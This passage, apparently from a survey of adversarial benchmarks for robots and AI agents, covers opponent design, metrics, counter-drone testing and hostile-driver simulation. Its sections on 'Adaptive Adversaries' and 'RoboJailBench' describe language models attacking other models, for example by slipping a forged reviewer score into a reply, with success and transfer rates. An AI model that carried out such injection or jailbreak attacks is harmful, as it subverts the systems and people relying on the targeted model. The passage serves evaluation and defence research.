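Time to failure can distinguish between agents that all eventually fail. Teoh and colleagues also ran their chase on real wheeled robots for up to 500 seconds, from six starting positions. Against the reference pursuer, the reference evader lasted 31 seconds on average, MADR's 15 and DeepReach's 11. In the three-second simulations, MADR's evader had performed much closer to the reference evader than to DeepReach's. Six starts are few, but the ordering suggests that small errors add up over a longer chase. An episode that reaches the time limit shows only that the agent lasted at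 least that long. Plotting the share of episodes still running at each moment avoids inventing a failure time for such episodes.

A recovery rate covers only episodes in which something went wrong, so it should be reported with the number of disruptions. A tracker that loses its target 50 times and finds it again 45 times has a recovery rate of 90%. One that loses it twice and finds it again once has a rate of 50%, but is almost certainly the better tracker.

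Partial progress is also worth recording because, as Abuelsamen notes, a robot that finishes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. Graded scores can also reduce testing time. In one comparison that Abuelsamen cites, testers needed 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference between two policies, but only 18 when they scored progress. Most agents fail most of the time against a strong opponent, so progress may be the only measure that distinguishes them. Graded scores need the same safeguards as any other score, since robot D would do very well if it earned credit for keeping the parcel undamaged.

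## What a standard protocol has to fix

A laboratory that wants to check another's contest result needs the same opponent or an equivalent one. Publishing a frozen opponent makes the result repeatable, but developers can then train their agents to beat it. The Go researchers did this successfully for every fixed attack they tried. Training a fresh opponent against each agent is a more thorough test, but the score depends partly on the attacker's skill and budget.

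### What a fixed opponent can miss

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, measured the difference with language models that bargain over 100 units. Each side has a private cost of 30, so an even split leaves both with a profit of 20, and both get zero if they fail to agree. The researchers first ran six models against an opponent with ordinary instructions. They then froze each model and searched for the instructions that earned the opponent the most against it.

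Before the search, the opponent averaged between 20.25 and 22 units of profit against each of the six models. After the search, it earned 39.1 against GPT-5.2 and 65 against GPT-OSS-120B, with the other four in between. A profit of 65 means the opponent took 95 of the 100 units and the tested model accepted a loss of 25, when it could have walked away and lost nothing. A benchmark that used only the opponent from before the search would have shown almost no difference between the models.

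The second set of results depends on the search as well as the models. A larger search might find a better way to exploit GPT-5.2, so anyone who repeats the test needs the search's four settings: the number of rounds, variants per set of instructions, episodes per variant and variants kept.

Using both frozen and fresh opponents makes sense. A frozen public set takes few resources to run and lets developers compare versions of an agent over several years. Supporting a claim that an agent withstands attack requires a fresh opponent with a stated budget.

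### Attacks on software agents

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a benchmark that generates its attacks live. One language model attacks another in 21 scenarios, for example by slipping a forged reviewer score into an author's reply so that the defender accepts the paper. A program checks whether the attack worked. The attacker has up to 15 attempts and sees its earlier ones, along with the defender's responses and feedback from the scorer. The defender starts each attempt with no memory of the others.

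Three models played both roles. With five battles for each scenario and pairing, this made 945 battles. The table shows the share of battles in which the attacker had succeeded:

| Defender | After 1 attempt | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Extra attempts would help even an attacker that learned nothing. If every attempt has the same independent chance $q$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

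$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q = 1\%$ and $k = 15$, this is 14%, not far below Gemini's 16.8%, so the table alone can't show that the attackers adapted. Jain and colleagues tested for adaptation separately on three scenarios, giving attackers 15 attempts with or without a record of what had happened so far. Attackers won 13 of 36 battles with the record and none without it. This is good evidence that learning between attempts mattered, at least in those scenarios.

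The defender's memory also affected the results. In another test, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that forgot earlier attempts and 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered them. When the researchers also rewrote the attackers' instructions to suit a defender with memory, attackers won only 8. Two laboratories could run the same models on the same scenarios and report very different rates because one cleared the defender's memory.

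Jain and colleagues also report that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone. This is weak evidence that using several attackers helps, because the three together had three times as many battles, and a comparison between attackers needs an equal number on each side. Against Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the best attacker found 15 successful inputs in 105 battles, and all three together found 25 in 315. If the best attacker had kept up its rate for 315 battles without repeating itself, it would have found 45.

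### Replaying successful attacks

Replaying a fixed sequence of inputs can show how much of an attack's success carries over to other models. Jain and colleagues replayed the input sequences from 62 successful battles three times against each of three models. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in 11.8% of trials against the other two.

The same word sequences failed about a third of the time, even against the original model. Language models can give different answers to the same input, and the researchers had selected sequences that worked once, so some had probably worked by chance. A single success is therefore poor evidence that an attack is reliable.

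The 11.8% average also combines very different success rates. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, or about 72%. All the other transfers together succeeded in 18 of 336, or about 5%. A public set of attacks collected against one model could therefore make most other models look safe because they had not been the target. Collecting attacks against a strong defender may help, but one pair of models is too little evidence to establish this.

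### What bodies and physics change

Replay is simple with text because each recorded input goes to a defender with no memory, so the defender's answer can't affect what comes next. In a physical scene, the tested robot may take a different path from the robot in the original episode. An opponent that repeats its recorded movements would then block an empty corridor, or drive into the robot when a live opponent would have avoided it. Running the opponent's frozen policy again lets it react, but its movements will differ each time. Both tests are useful, and testers should report which one they ran.

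In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attacker can wait as long as necessary for a reply, and slow thinking puts neither side at a disadvantage. A drone, however, keeps moving while its computer works out the next command. A robot policy could lose a contest on a slow computer and win it on a fast one, so the protocol also has to fix the hardware or the delay for both sides.

In a simulator, a tester can reset the scene exactly if the saved state is complete. On real robots, batteries run down, motors heat up and falls cause damage, so the fifteenth attempt is not quite the same test as the first. Testers would keep these changes from favouring one agent by alternating the agents under test, so that each meets a fresh and a worn opponent equally often.

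A software agent can usually refuse a bad request, whereas a robot may face an opponent that no robot could get past. Exploitability accounts for such opponents in principle because it compares the agent with an optimal policy. Nobody knows the optimal policy for a full robot, so the protocol has to limit the opponent's body and speed and check that the task is still possible. For example, testers could give a controller exact positions and see whether it can finish the task against the same opponent.

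### Describing the opponent and its budget

A protocol should give the opponent's reward as a formula. For instance, calling the rival dog in CoMaTrack-Bench "competitive" does not tell readers that the rival gains nothing when the tested dog fails. The opponent's size, mass and top speed matter mainly in relation to those of the tested robot. A capture rate of 60% could be excellent for a pursuer slower than its opponent but poor for a faster one.

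Some opponents train with exact positions and then compete using only cameras, so the protocol should list an opponent's sensors for both training and competition. It should also list the opponent's access to the tested agent at each stage.

The budget includes the length of training, the number of training runs, the rule for choosing which trained opponent to use, and the number of attempts in the scored contest. It is useful to report results at several budgets. Jain and colleagues obtained their one-attempt rates without running new battles, by scoring the saved ones at an earlier cutoff. Similarly, testers who save an opponent at intervals during training could plot the agent's success against the opponent's training time. If success is still falling at the end, as the software agents' security was after 15 attempts, the final number depends on when the tester stopped.

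The order of moves matters as much as the budget. Before the attacker starts, developers should record a digital fingerprint of the frozen agent's files so others can confirm that nothing changed. If they repair the agent afterwards, it needs a new attack with at least the same budget.

### Public and hidden opponents

A standard protocol needs one set of opponents for development and another, unseen by developers, for testing. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes an open competition in March and April 2026 that had both. Teams practised on ten development scenarios, and the organisers scored them on 21 held-out scenarios over 18,422 battles. Every team used the same language model, so teams differed only in the software they built around it. Attack success still varied by 26.5 percentage points between defenders and 23.3 points between attackers. A robot benchmark that named the policy but not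 the surrounding software could miss a difference of this size.

Jain and colleagues have since released the scenarios and the records of the battles. This lets others check the work, but it also lets future developers train on scenarios that used to be hidden. A lasting benchmark needs a schedule for replacing its hidden opponents.

For robots, hidden opponents should also differ in kind. Opponents trained by the same method from different random seeds would probably share many habits. The net-carrying drone, for example, could not catch a hovering target, a very simple opponent but one unlike those it had trained against. A scripted opponent, a frozen one from another laboratory and a person would make a more varied hidden set than three opponents from the same training process.

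### Starts, endings and controls

Starting positions can decide a short contest. Testers should sample every agent's starts from the same published distribution and keep the exact positions hidden until scoring. If the opponent may choose its own start, that choice is part of its strategy and makes it stronger. When two robots play the same role, as in boxing, testers can run each start twice, swapping sides for the second run.

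The stopping rules have to cover contact, time limits and technical failures as well as wins and losses. In the software competition, 838 battles failed because of the defenders' infrastructure, and the organisers excluded them from the results. Attackers won 19.6% of the remaining battles, a figure that would have been 23.2% if the failed battles had counted as attacker wins. Excluding failures is reasonable when a server goes down, but harder to justify when a robot's own software crashes during a chase, because the crash leaves the robot stopped in front of its opponent.

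A passive control repeats the same episodes with the opponent's body in the same place but inactive. The opponent's behaviour can explain only the difference between the active and passive results. CoMaTrack-Bench averages the results for its stationary dog with those for the other versions, so this difference isn't visible. Replaying the opponent's recorded path would be a useful second control.

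### Shared metrics for harmful instructions

An agent could also resist every attack by refusing to do anything. The shared metrics in *RoboJailBench* account for this. Each image in the benchmark comes with a harmful goal and a harmless one, such as smashing a water bottle on the counter and putting it in a drawer. Yeke and colleagues drew up 18 categories of harm from industrial safety standards, Asimov's laws and reports of real incidents.

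The security rate $S$ is one minus the average success rate of the attacks, and the utility rate $U$ is the share of harmless goals that the model accepts. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

A model that refuses everything has $S = 100\%$ and $U = 0$, so it scores zero.

The combined score works well against blanket refusal but less well against an attacker who can choose a method. On images from self-driving cars, four kinds of attack succeeded against an undefended Gemini robotics model in 98%, 70%, 1% and 1% of cases. Security therefore averages 57.5%, which with 98% utility gives a combined score of 72.5%. If the attacker always used the most successful method, security would be 2% and the combined score about 4%. Adding the RoboGuard defence raised the reported score to 77.7%, although the most successful attack still worked 98% of the time. The benchmark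 should report the result for the most successful attack next to the average.

*RoboJailBench* standardises a test for a narrower threat than an opponent acting in the scene. The model receives one still image and an instruction, and answers only "okay" or "deny", so the score measures which instructions the model accepts, not whether a robot could carry them out. Yeke and colleagues suggest adding a physics simulator that updates the images, so that an attacker could change its strategy as the scene develops.

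### Formal tests with hostile drones

The most detailed formal test method considered here is for systems that detect drones. The drone's pilot is uncooperative, but the system under test is a set of sensors, not a moving robot. Janes (2023) quoted the Belgian roboticist Geert De Cubber as saying that several companies claimed to detect 90% or 95% of drones. De Cubber said that "these performance claims are worthless" without a standard test.

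The EU-funded COURAGEOUS project developed a method for testing systems that detect, track and identify drones. The European standards body CEN published it in October 2024 as CWA 18150, *Unmanned aircraft systems*. This is a workshop agreement, a public reference document that is not an official European standard. The method doesn't test whether systems can stop drones.

CEN describes the opposing drone's physical properties in unusual detail. Testers record its height, diameter and weight, how bright it looks to a camera, how much heat it gives off, how loud it is from a metre away and which radio link it uses. They also choose whether it starts in the open, outside the sensors' view or behind a building, hill or tree. All these factors can affect whether a particular sensor detects it.

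Under the method, testers also compare the sensors' output with data from a GPS logger on the drone rather than with the flight plan, because wind can push a drone off its planned route. Clocks on the drones and sensors must agree. Ideally, competing systems face the same flights at the same time, but radars can interfere with one another and may have to take turns. If they do, testers need to record the weather and radio conditions during each turn.

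There is also a test with no drone, to measure false alarms. This is a good passive control, but the suggested false alarm rate doesn't suit it. CEN defines that rate as false alarms divided by all alarms. With no drone present, every alarm is false, so the rate is 100% whether the system gives one alarm in a week or a thousand. Another of CEN's metrics, the average number of false tracks over time, doesn't have this problem.

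### How adversarial the drone tests are

CEN calls its approach "Adversarial Testing" and has a red team act as an intruder trying to get past the defences. In its sample script, though, the opponent doesn't adapt. A DJI Matrice 300 flies along saved waypoints at 100 metres and 20 metres per second, and it would follow the same route whether or not the sensors had spotted it. The script gives enough detail, including the drone's serial number, for another team to repeat the flight closely.

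*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), an overview by the project team, explains this choice as a compromise. Developers need repeatable tests in controlled conditions to find a system's limits, while police and other users need to know how it works in ordinary weather and surroundings. In trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain, the team combined planned flights with "blind free-flight missions" by police units, which were meant to produce more erratic movement. Because the police pilots could improvise, their flights were probably closer to a real intruder's than the planned ones were. Telling the pilots which flights the sensors had missed and letting them try again would make the test even harder.

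The method includes ten scenarios, such as smuggling drugs into a prison or flying over a stadium. They are useful as templates, but not always precise enough to repeat. In the nuclear plant scenario, the description gives the drone's weight as over 15 kg, while the table below it gives a maximum take-off mass under 4 kg. The stadium scenario has the same contradiction. A laboratory would have to guess the size of the opponent drone, and that guess could easily change a radar's test result.

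Users also choose how much weight each metric gets in the final score, so each score needs to be published with its weights. The trial data are not public because they could reveal weaknesses in systems that protect real sites, so outsiders can't check the results or compare a new system with the old ones. An independent test centre could hold the data and the hidden flights, and publish only the scores.

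The project team calls the focus on detection alone "highly artificial" and wants future tests to include stopping the drone. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Europe's UAS and Counter-UAS Reset*, the EU's drone action plan supports turning the method into a full standard and proposes a counter-drone centre by early 2027. Once a test includes interception, the drone and the defence will affect each other's movements, and the protocol will need most of the rules of a robot contest.

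### A reporting table

The second column below applies to any benchmark with an opponent. The last two columns show how it would apply to the software benchmark and the drone method.

| Item | What to report | Jain and colleagues | CEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The opponent's reward or instructions, and the check that decides the result | Make the defender break the scenario's rule | Get past the defences |
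| Body | Size, mass and speed relative to the tested agent | None | Size, weight, appearance, heat, noise and radio link, with speed in each script |
| Senses and knowledge | Sensors in training and in scored episodes, and access to the tested agent | Past attempts, responses and scorer's feedback | None needed for a scripted flight |
| Budget | Training time, number of runs, selection rule and attempts | No extra training, up to 15 attempts | No training, scripted flights |
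| Start | Starting positions, and what each side remembers | Attacker remembers, defender does not | In the open, out of view or behind cover |
| Ending | Time limit, contact rules and treatment of technical failures | First success or 15 attempts | Set by the flight plan |
| Public and hidden tests | What developers could practise on, and when hidden tests expire | 10 practice scenarios, 21 held out until their release | 10 public scenarios, with room for more |
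| Order of moves | Whether the attack began after developers froze the agent | Live attacks on a finished defender | Flights planned before the trial |
| Control | The same scene with an inactive opponent, and with none | Attacker without a record, in three scenarios | No drone |
| Results | Scores for each opponent, with the number of episodes and the uncertainty | Rates by scenario and pairing, with 95% intervals | Scores from 0 to 1, with weights chosen by users |

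## Realism of hostile road users in driving simulation

A tester can specify an opponent fully without knowing whether a robot would ever meet one like it. Driving is the best field for studying this problem because researchers have far more recordings of ordinary road behaviour than of people boxing with robots or sabotaging kitchens. Crashes are very rare in those recordings, so testers usually change how one vehicle drives in a recorded scene until it endangers the tested car. They then check whether the altered vehicle still moves like real traffic.

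### Searching for a collision

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) represents the attacking vehicle's next few seconds of motion as a list of accelerations and changes in curvature, each within set bounds. A bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one back wheel, turns the list into a path, so the vehicle cannot slide sideways or turn on the spot. AdvSim then alters the laser scans to match the new path, runs the tested car's software on them and scores its plan. The score rises with collisions, broken traffic rules, discomfort and deviation from what the human driver did in the recording. A search algorithm repeatedly proposes new lists using only this score.

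AdvSim also rejects any attack that would have hit the car if it had followed the human driver's recorded path. This leaves at least one safe way through the scene, which few of the robot contests can guarantee.

A car can obey physical limits and still weave between lanes for no reason, so later methods add a model trained on recorded traffic. STRIVE (2022) compresses possible futures of the scene into a short list of numbers and searches over them, which keeps its candidates close to traffic the model has learned. CAT (2023) samples several plausible paths for the hostile car from a trajectory predictor and picks the one that would have hit the tested car in the most earlier runs.

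Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions*, write the problem out explicitly. In simplified notation, their system, IntSim, looks for the attacker's path that solves

$$\max \sum_t \big[\log p_{\text{acc}}(a_t) + \lambda \log p_{\text{jerk}}(j_t)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|v_t\| \le v_{\max},\quad \|a_t\| \le a_{\max},\quad m_t \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } t, \quad\text{and}\quad D_t \le D_{\text{hit}} \ \text{ for some } t$$

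Here $v_t$, $a_t$ and $j_t$ are the attacker's velocity, acceleration and jerk, and $p_{\text{acc}}$ and $p_{\text{jerk}}$ describe how common each acceleration and jerk value is in human driving. $m_t$ is the distance to the edge of the road, negative once the vehicle has left it, and $D_t$ is the distance to the tested car's expected position. The attacker's turning rate is also limited. The attacker takes the path most like human driving among those that cause a collision. IntSim then keeps only the end point of this path and uses a learned traffic model to fill in the rest.

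### What the usual checks measure

The simplest check is the off-road rate, the share of scenarios in which the attacker leaves the drivable area. We should not expect this rate to reach zero. When Huang and colleagues applied the check to the original recordings in two large collections of real driving, it flagged 9.4% of the vehicles in nuScenes and 11.0% in Waymo's data. These drivers may have used driveways or verges, or the maps may be slightly wrong.

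A second check uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the distributions of acceleration or yaw (the direction in which the vehicle points) in simulated and recorded driving. The distance is the smallest average change to the simulated values that would make their distribution match the recorded one. If every simulated car braked 1 m/s² harder than its recorded counterpart, the distance would be 1 m/s². The measure ignores order and context, so a simulated car that braked at green lights and accelerated at red ones could still have a distance of zero.

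IntSim's ablation on nuScenes, in which the tested car seems to have simply replayed its recorded path, shows how much the verdict depends on the check:

| Version of the attacker | Collisions | Off road before impact | Off road on the whole planned path | Acceleration distance | Jerk distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned traffic model, no attack | 1.4% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Optimisation alone | 45.6% | 9.9% | 16.0% | 0.05 | 0.81 |
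| Optimisation and learned model (IntSim) | 40.6% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Crude goal and learned model | 75.9% | 20.3% | 24.1% | 1.91 | 6.07 |

The two middle rows have the same off-road rate up to impact, but the whole path shows that the optimiser's vehicle was often heading off the road when the collision stopped it. Optimisation alone looks the most realistic of the four by acceleration, but less realistic than IntSim by jerk. IntSim's attacker also scores better than the peaceful traffic model on both distances, so a good distance doesn't mean that a vehicle behaves like an ordinary driver.

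The trade-off is clearest in the last row, where aiming at a point between the attacker and the tested car's expected path nearly doubled the collision rate but made every measure of realism much worse.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

A third check is likelihood, the probability of the recorded behaviour if the simulator were correct. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, built the first public contest for simulated traffic around this idea. According to *TerraZero* (2026), each scene is a 9.1-second recording, and entrants get the first 1.1 seconds. They then produce 32 simulations of the remaining 8 seconds, for up to 128 road users.

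The current version, described on the page Waymo's *Sim Agents*, uses metrics from 2025. They cover ten features in three groups:

- motion, meaning speed and acceleration, both along the path and in turning
- interaction, meaning collisions, the distance to the nearest object and the time to collision
- the map, meaning off-road driving, the distance to the road edge and red-light violations, which Waymo added in 2025

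For each feature, the evaluator builds a histogram from the 32 simulated futures and looks up the probability of what actually happened. If the real car and 8 of its 32 simulated versions were travelling at 9–10 m/s at some moment, the likelihood is roughly 25%. A weighted average over the features gives a realism score between 0 and 1. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because drivers can respond to the same situation in different ways and the recording contains only one of those responses.

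*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists scores of 0.7855 for SMART-R1 and 0.7200 for VBD, two traffic models on the 2025 leaderboard. These scores are useful for comparing models of ordinary traffic but would be misleading for attackers. Recorded scenes contain almost no collisions, and collisions weigh more heavily than distance in the final score, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). A vehicle designed to cause crashes would therefore lose points when it succeeded.

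The score can also miss unsafe driving in ordinary traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than self-play policies that scored 0.725. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the official evaluator covers only selected road users, and adds rates of abnormal events among all moving road users. *RLFTSim* (2026) trains traffic models directly on the realism score, which may well improve the traffic but makes the score less independent as evidence of that improvement.

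Waymo requires entrants to keep the model of the self-driving car separate from the model of other road users, so that a new version of the car could in principle replace the old one. The scoring can't measure how well such a replacement would work, because it compares the simulation with what people did around the recorded car, and no recording shows how they would have responded to a car that drove differently.

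### Counting off-road driving as unrealistic

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model*, treat leaving the road as a fault. Their generator starts from random noise in a compressed description of the scene and removes the noise step by step until it describes plausible traffic. At each step, it decodes the description into paths and nudges the attacker towards the tested car and away from road edges and other vehicles. It then ranks several finished candidates, with a penalty for any that break acceleration limits. They compared the result with their versions of AdvSim and STRIVE, with a rule-based planner driving the tested car:

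| Share of cases | AdvSim | STRIVE | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker hits the tested car | 24.72% | 22.69% | 38.17% |
| Attacker leaves the road | 15.60% | 18.94% | 11.49% |
| Other vehicles leave the road | 14.85% | 16.64% | 16.83% |
| Attacker hits another vehicle | 0.56% | 0.90% | 5.68% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that their attackers are both more effective and more realistic. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on which measure of realism one uses. The new attacker hit bystanders about ten times as often as AdvSim's and six times as often as STRIVE's, and hitting a third car on the way to the target is hardly more realistic than clipping a kerb.

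The attacker's 11.49% off-road rate also partly reflects the method, since the generator steers the attacker away from the road edge and the rate measures whether that worked. Ordinary vehicles in the same scenes left the road more often than the attacker did, so it is hard to interpret a few points' change in the attacker's rate as a change in how human it looks.

### Grounding attackers in real crashes

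Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RCG* that an attacker should resemble vehicles in real accidents. They do not penalise the attacker for leaving the road, which they argue is common in such accidents.

The researchers started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents and kept roughly 144 scenarios, dropping videos that were too poor in quality to process, began too late or showed unavoidable collisions. Software estimated the position of each vehicle from the video, which gave 385 trajectories of road users involved in the accidents. People then labelled each road user's role and whether its manoeuvres made the situation safer or more dangerous.

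RCG trains a network on a large set of everyday driving to place similar behaviour close together, and then adjusts it using the crash trajectories. It takes the candidate paths that come closest to the tested car and picks the one nearest to known unsafe behaviour. This rule can replace the selection rule in existing systems. Stoler and colleagues tried it in CAT and in SEAL, an earlier attacker of their own:

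| Scenarios | Tested car succeeds | Acceleration distance | Yaw distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified traffic | 55.5% | 0.032 | 0.134 |
| CAT | 32.1% | 0.291 | 0.136 |
| CAT with RCG | 39.2% | 0.281 | 0.135 |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 0.160 | 0.135 |
| SEAL with RCG | 39.1% | 0.117 | 0.135 |

With RCG, the attackers became less dangerous, and the tested cars' success rates rose by six or seven points. Accelerations came closer to the recordings, clearly for SEAL and barely for CAT. The yaw distance is nearly the same in every row, including the one without an attacker, so it is of almost no use here for comparing attackers.

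Both distances compare the attacker with what the same vehicle did in the original, uneventful recording, so realism is judged against ordinary driving even though crashes guide the choice of attack. Stoler and colleagues call the distances a rough proxy and also compare types of impact. They found that RCG produced more near misses and glancing blows, and fewer cars driving straight into the side of the tested vehicle.

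They also trained driving agents against each attacker and report that RCG raised success by an average of 9.2% in relative terms. Averaged over seven test settings, success rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL. Crash rates hardly changed, from 28.5% to 28.6% with CAT and from 31.3% to 30.7% with SEAL. Nearly all the improvement came from agents leaving the road less often, perhaps because a less extreme attacker gives them less reason to swerve wildly.

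A sensible compromise on off-road driving would be to record how long before impact the car leaves the road. A car that mounts the pavement half a second before impact looks like many real accidents. One that drives along the pavement for five seconds first doesn't, although a person determined to hit something might do that.

### Does the attacker react to the planner?

Many simulated road users can't respond to the tested car. Popular simulators mostly rely on simple rules or replayed recordings, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026). CAT's attacker learns from the tested car's earlier runs but then follows a fixed path, regardless of what the car does in the current run.

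Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, dealt with this by giving the attacker a policy. The attacker starts on a path chosen much as CAT's is, but shortly before the expected collision it switches to short skills learned from simulated driving, such as cutting in or braking hard, choosing each one according to the current situation.

Results from IntSim suggest that an attacker causes far fewer collisions when the target car can react. On Waymo's data, CAT's attacker hit a car that replayed its recorded path in 89.8% of scenarios. When a learned planner drove the car, the collision rate fell to 36.7%, and that planner crashed in 19.0% of scenarios even without an attacker. A collision rate against a replayed car is therefore very weak evidence of how dangerous the attacker would be to a working planner.

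The newest crash-based work returned to fixed scenarios. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces CrashSim, which uses a vision-language model to pick a vehicle in a recorded scene that could plausibly create a hazard. CrashSim then retrieves a similar crash or near-crash from a large American study of everyday driving and uses its movements and timing to guide a diffusion model. Statistics from the US road safety agency NHTSA help keep the mix of crash types realistic.

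The resulting dataset, nuCrash, has more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios. The researchers generated them with the tested car following its recorded path. They then had each of five planners drive the car in this fixed set of scenarios. The gap between the best and worst planner, on a normalised scale, grew from 0.08 in ordinary scenes to 0.58 in nuCrash.

The larger gap shows that the scenarios separate planners that look alike in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show that they rank those planners correctly. A planner that drives slightly slower than the human did could avoid a scripted crash without detecting the danger. Peng and colleagues list more reactive surrounding traffic as future work. In the meantime, they could shift each planner's starting position by a metre or two and check whether the ranking stays the same.

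### From realistic to threatening

An attacker grounded in real crashes is not necessarily a realistic model of a hostile driver, because crash records mostly show people making mistakes. In RCG's labels, 117 manoeuvres made matters worse, and in 83 of them the road user took no evasive action. Stoler and colleagues describe missed perceptions and failures of anticipation. They label 155 road users as "aggressors", but the term refers to their role in the accident, not their motive. Huang and colleagues state that aggressive driving causes most accidents, but even if it does, an aggressive driver usually wants to get somewhere quickly, and a collision would prevent that.

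In real crashes, the emergency response, mostly hard braking, takes up 32% of the sequence leading to the collision, compared with 22% in CrashSim's scenarios and 12% when the researchers switch off its retrieval of real crashes. STRIVE's attackers mostly keep accelerating until they hit the tested car. Peng and colleagues count this as implausible, which is fair if the other driver has made a mistake. But someone who wanted to hit the car would have no reason to brake, so STRIVE's attackers may be the better model of deliberate harm. Other hostile behaviour, such as holding up a robotaxi, doesn't require a collision.

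Accident data can still be useful here, because a hostile driver has the same tyres, brakes and roads as a careless one. A manoeuvre recorded in a crash is good evidence that a vehicle can do it, and an attacker could do it on purpose. A manoeuvre's absence from the records is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because 144 accidents won't include everything a determined driver could manage.

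Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the behaviours found in crash records, $\mathcal{H}$ those open to a hostile driver and $\mathcal{F}$ everything that physics allows. Each set lies inside the next, so the tested car's worst scores against them satisfy

$$\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{F}} U(\pi,\nu)\ \le\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{H}} U(\pi,\nu)\ \le\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{C}} U(\pi,\nu)$$

A perfect search over crash-like behaviour overestimates how well a planner handles hostile drivers, while a perfect search over everything physically possible underestimates it. Reporting both scores would at least bracket the planner's true performance. The dispute about realism doesn't need to be settled if the planner does well even against attackers limited only by physics, but it matters a great deal if the planner fails only against those attackers.

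The crash-like set also has to come from real crashes, and not all "crash data" does. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its motorway crashes by combining the positions of real vehicles at different moments, so that cars that never met appear to collide. Its intersection crashes come from running a traffic model until vehicles collide. Such data can help train a generator, but matching them shows only that one simulation resembles another. RCG uses real accidents, but software estimated their speeds and distances from fixed cameras, so they are a weak basis for precise limits on acceleration. Testers would do better to set those limits by measuring how hard real cars can brake and turn.

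## Checking simulated opponents against people and incidents

Limits measured on real tyres and brakes tell a tester what a hostile car could do, but not what a hostile driver would do. The same gap exists for other robots. Liu and colleagues describe CoMaTrack-Bench as "rigorous, real-world-aligned evaluation", but they don't compare its second robot dog with any real rival. To support such a claim, a tester would have to answer four questions, which need different kinds of evidence:

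| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Can a real body carry out the opponent's actions? | Measurements of how people and machines move, and runs of the same manoeuvre on hardware |
| Do real adversaries behave that way? | Recordings of people trying to beat the robot, and incident records that include failed attempts |
| Do they have the skill and access? | Trials with people of different abilities, who get a known amount of practice and information |
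| Do they want that outcome? | Interviews, public statements and court records that explain why people interfered with robots |

Evidence that a simulated opponent's behaviour is physically possible tells us little about whether people would know how to do it or want to. AgilePE's flights showed that real quadrotors can carry out the learned manoeuvres, but not that any hostile pilot would choose them. A person would need to know where to stand, and have a reason to stand there, to copy the loitering that froze Lim and Soh's robot.

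Physical feasibility is usually the easiest of the four to check. In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) analysed how elite players move before setting targets for their robot's workspace and physical performance. Testers could use the same measurements to limit a simulated player's movements. Behaviour and skill are harder to judge without watching people try to win.

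### What players found against DeepMind's robot

D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, had 29 people each play three games against a robot arm built by Google DeepMind. None had faced it before. A professional coach had already sorted the players into four levels, and the robot's results depended heavily on the level:

| Opponents | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
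|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced and advanced+ | 0% | 34% |

The robot won 45% of matches overall, but that figure depends mostly on who took part. If only beginners had played, none would have beaten it.

Before the matches, the researchers had identified several weaknesses, most notably heavy underspin (backward rotation of the ball), very fast balls, very low balls and balls that land close to the net. Skilled players discovered the underspin problem. Players who mentioned it after the second or third game were significantly more likely to have won their match. They were also better players, which could explain some of the link, but the robot's return rates also indicate a weakness against underspin. It returned only half of the balls with some underspin, and its return rate soon fell to zero as underspin increased, while it still returned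 60% of balls with a topspin of about 80 radians per second. Only a few players mentioned fast balls or balls that land close to the net.

Some intermediate players recognised a weakness but could not hit the shots needed to exploit it, and beginners mostly didn't recognise one. A simulated opponent that hits perfect underspin every time would therefore be a poor model of most of these players, even though people do use that tactic.

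Players also improved with practice. The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player, but by the second game the better intermediates had found weak points. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that players improved partly because they were getting used to a loud robot and an unfamiliar paddle. Whatever the cause, a test that gave each person only one game would have made the robot look stronger than it was.

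Players exploited the scoring rules too. The robot could not serve, so the human always served, and neither side could win or lose a point until the robot returned the ball. So some skilled players kept trying risky serves at the limit of what the robot could handle. A simulated opponent trained under ordinary rules would have had no reason to do this.

### Whether simulation predicted the weakness

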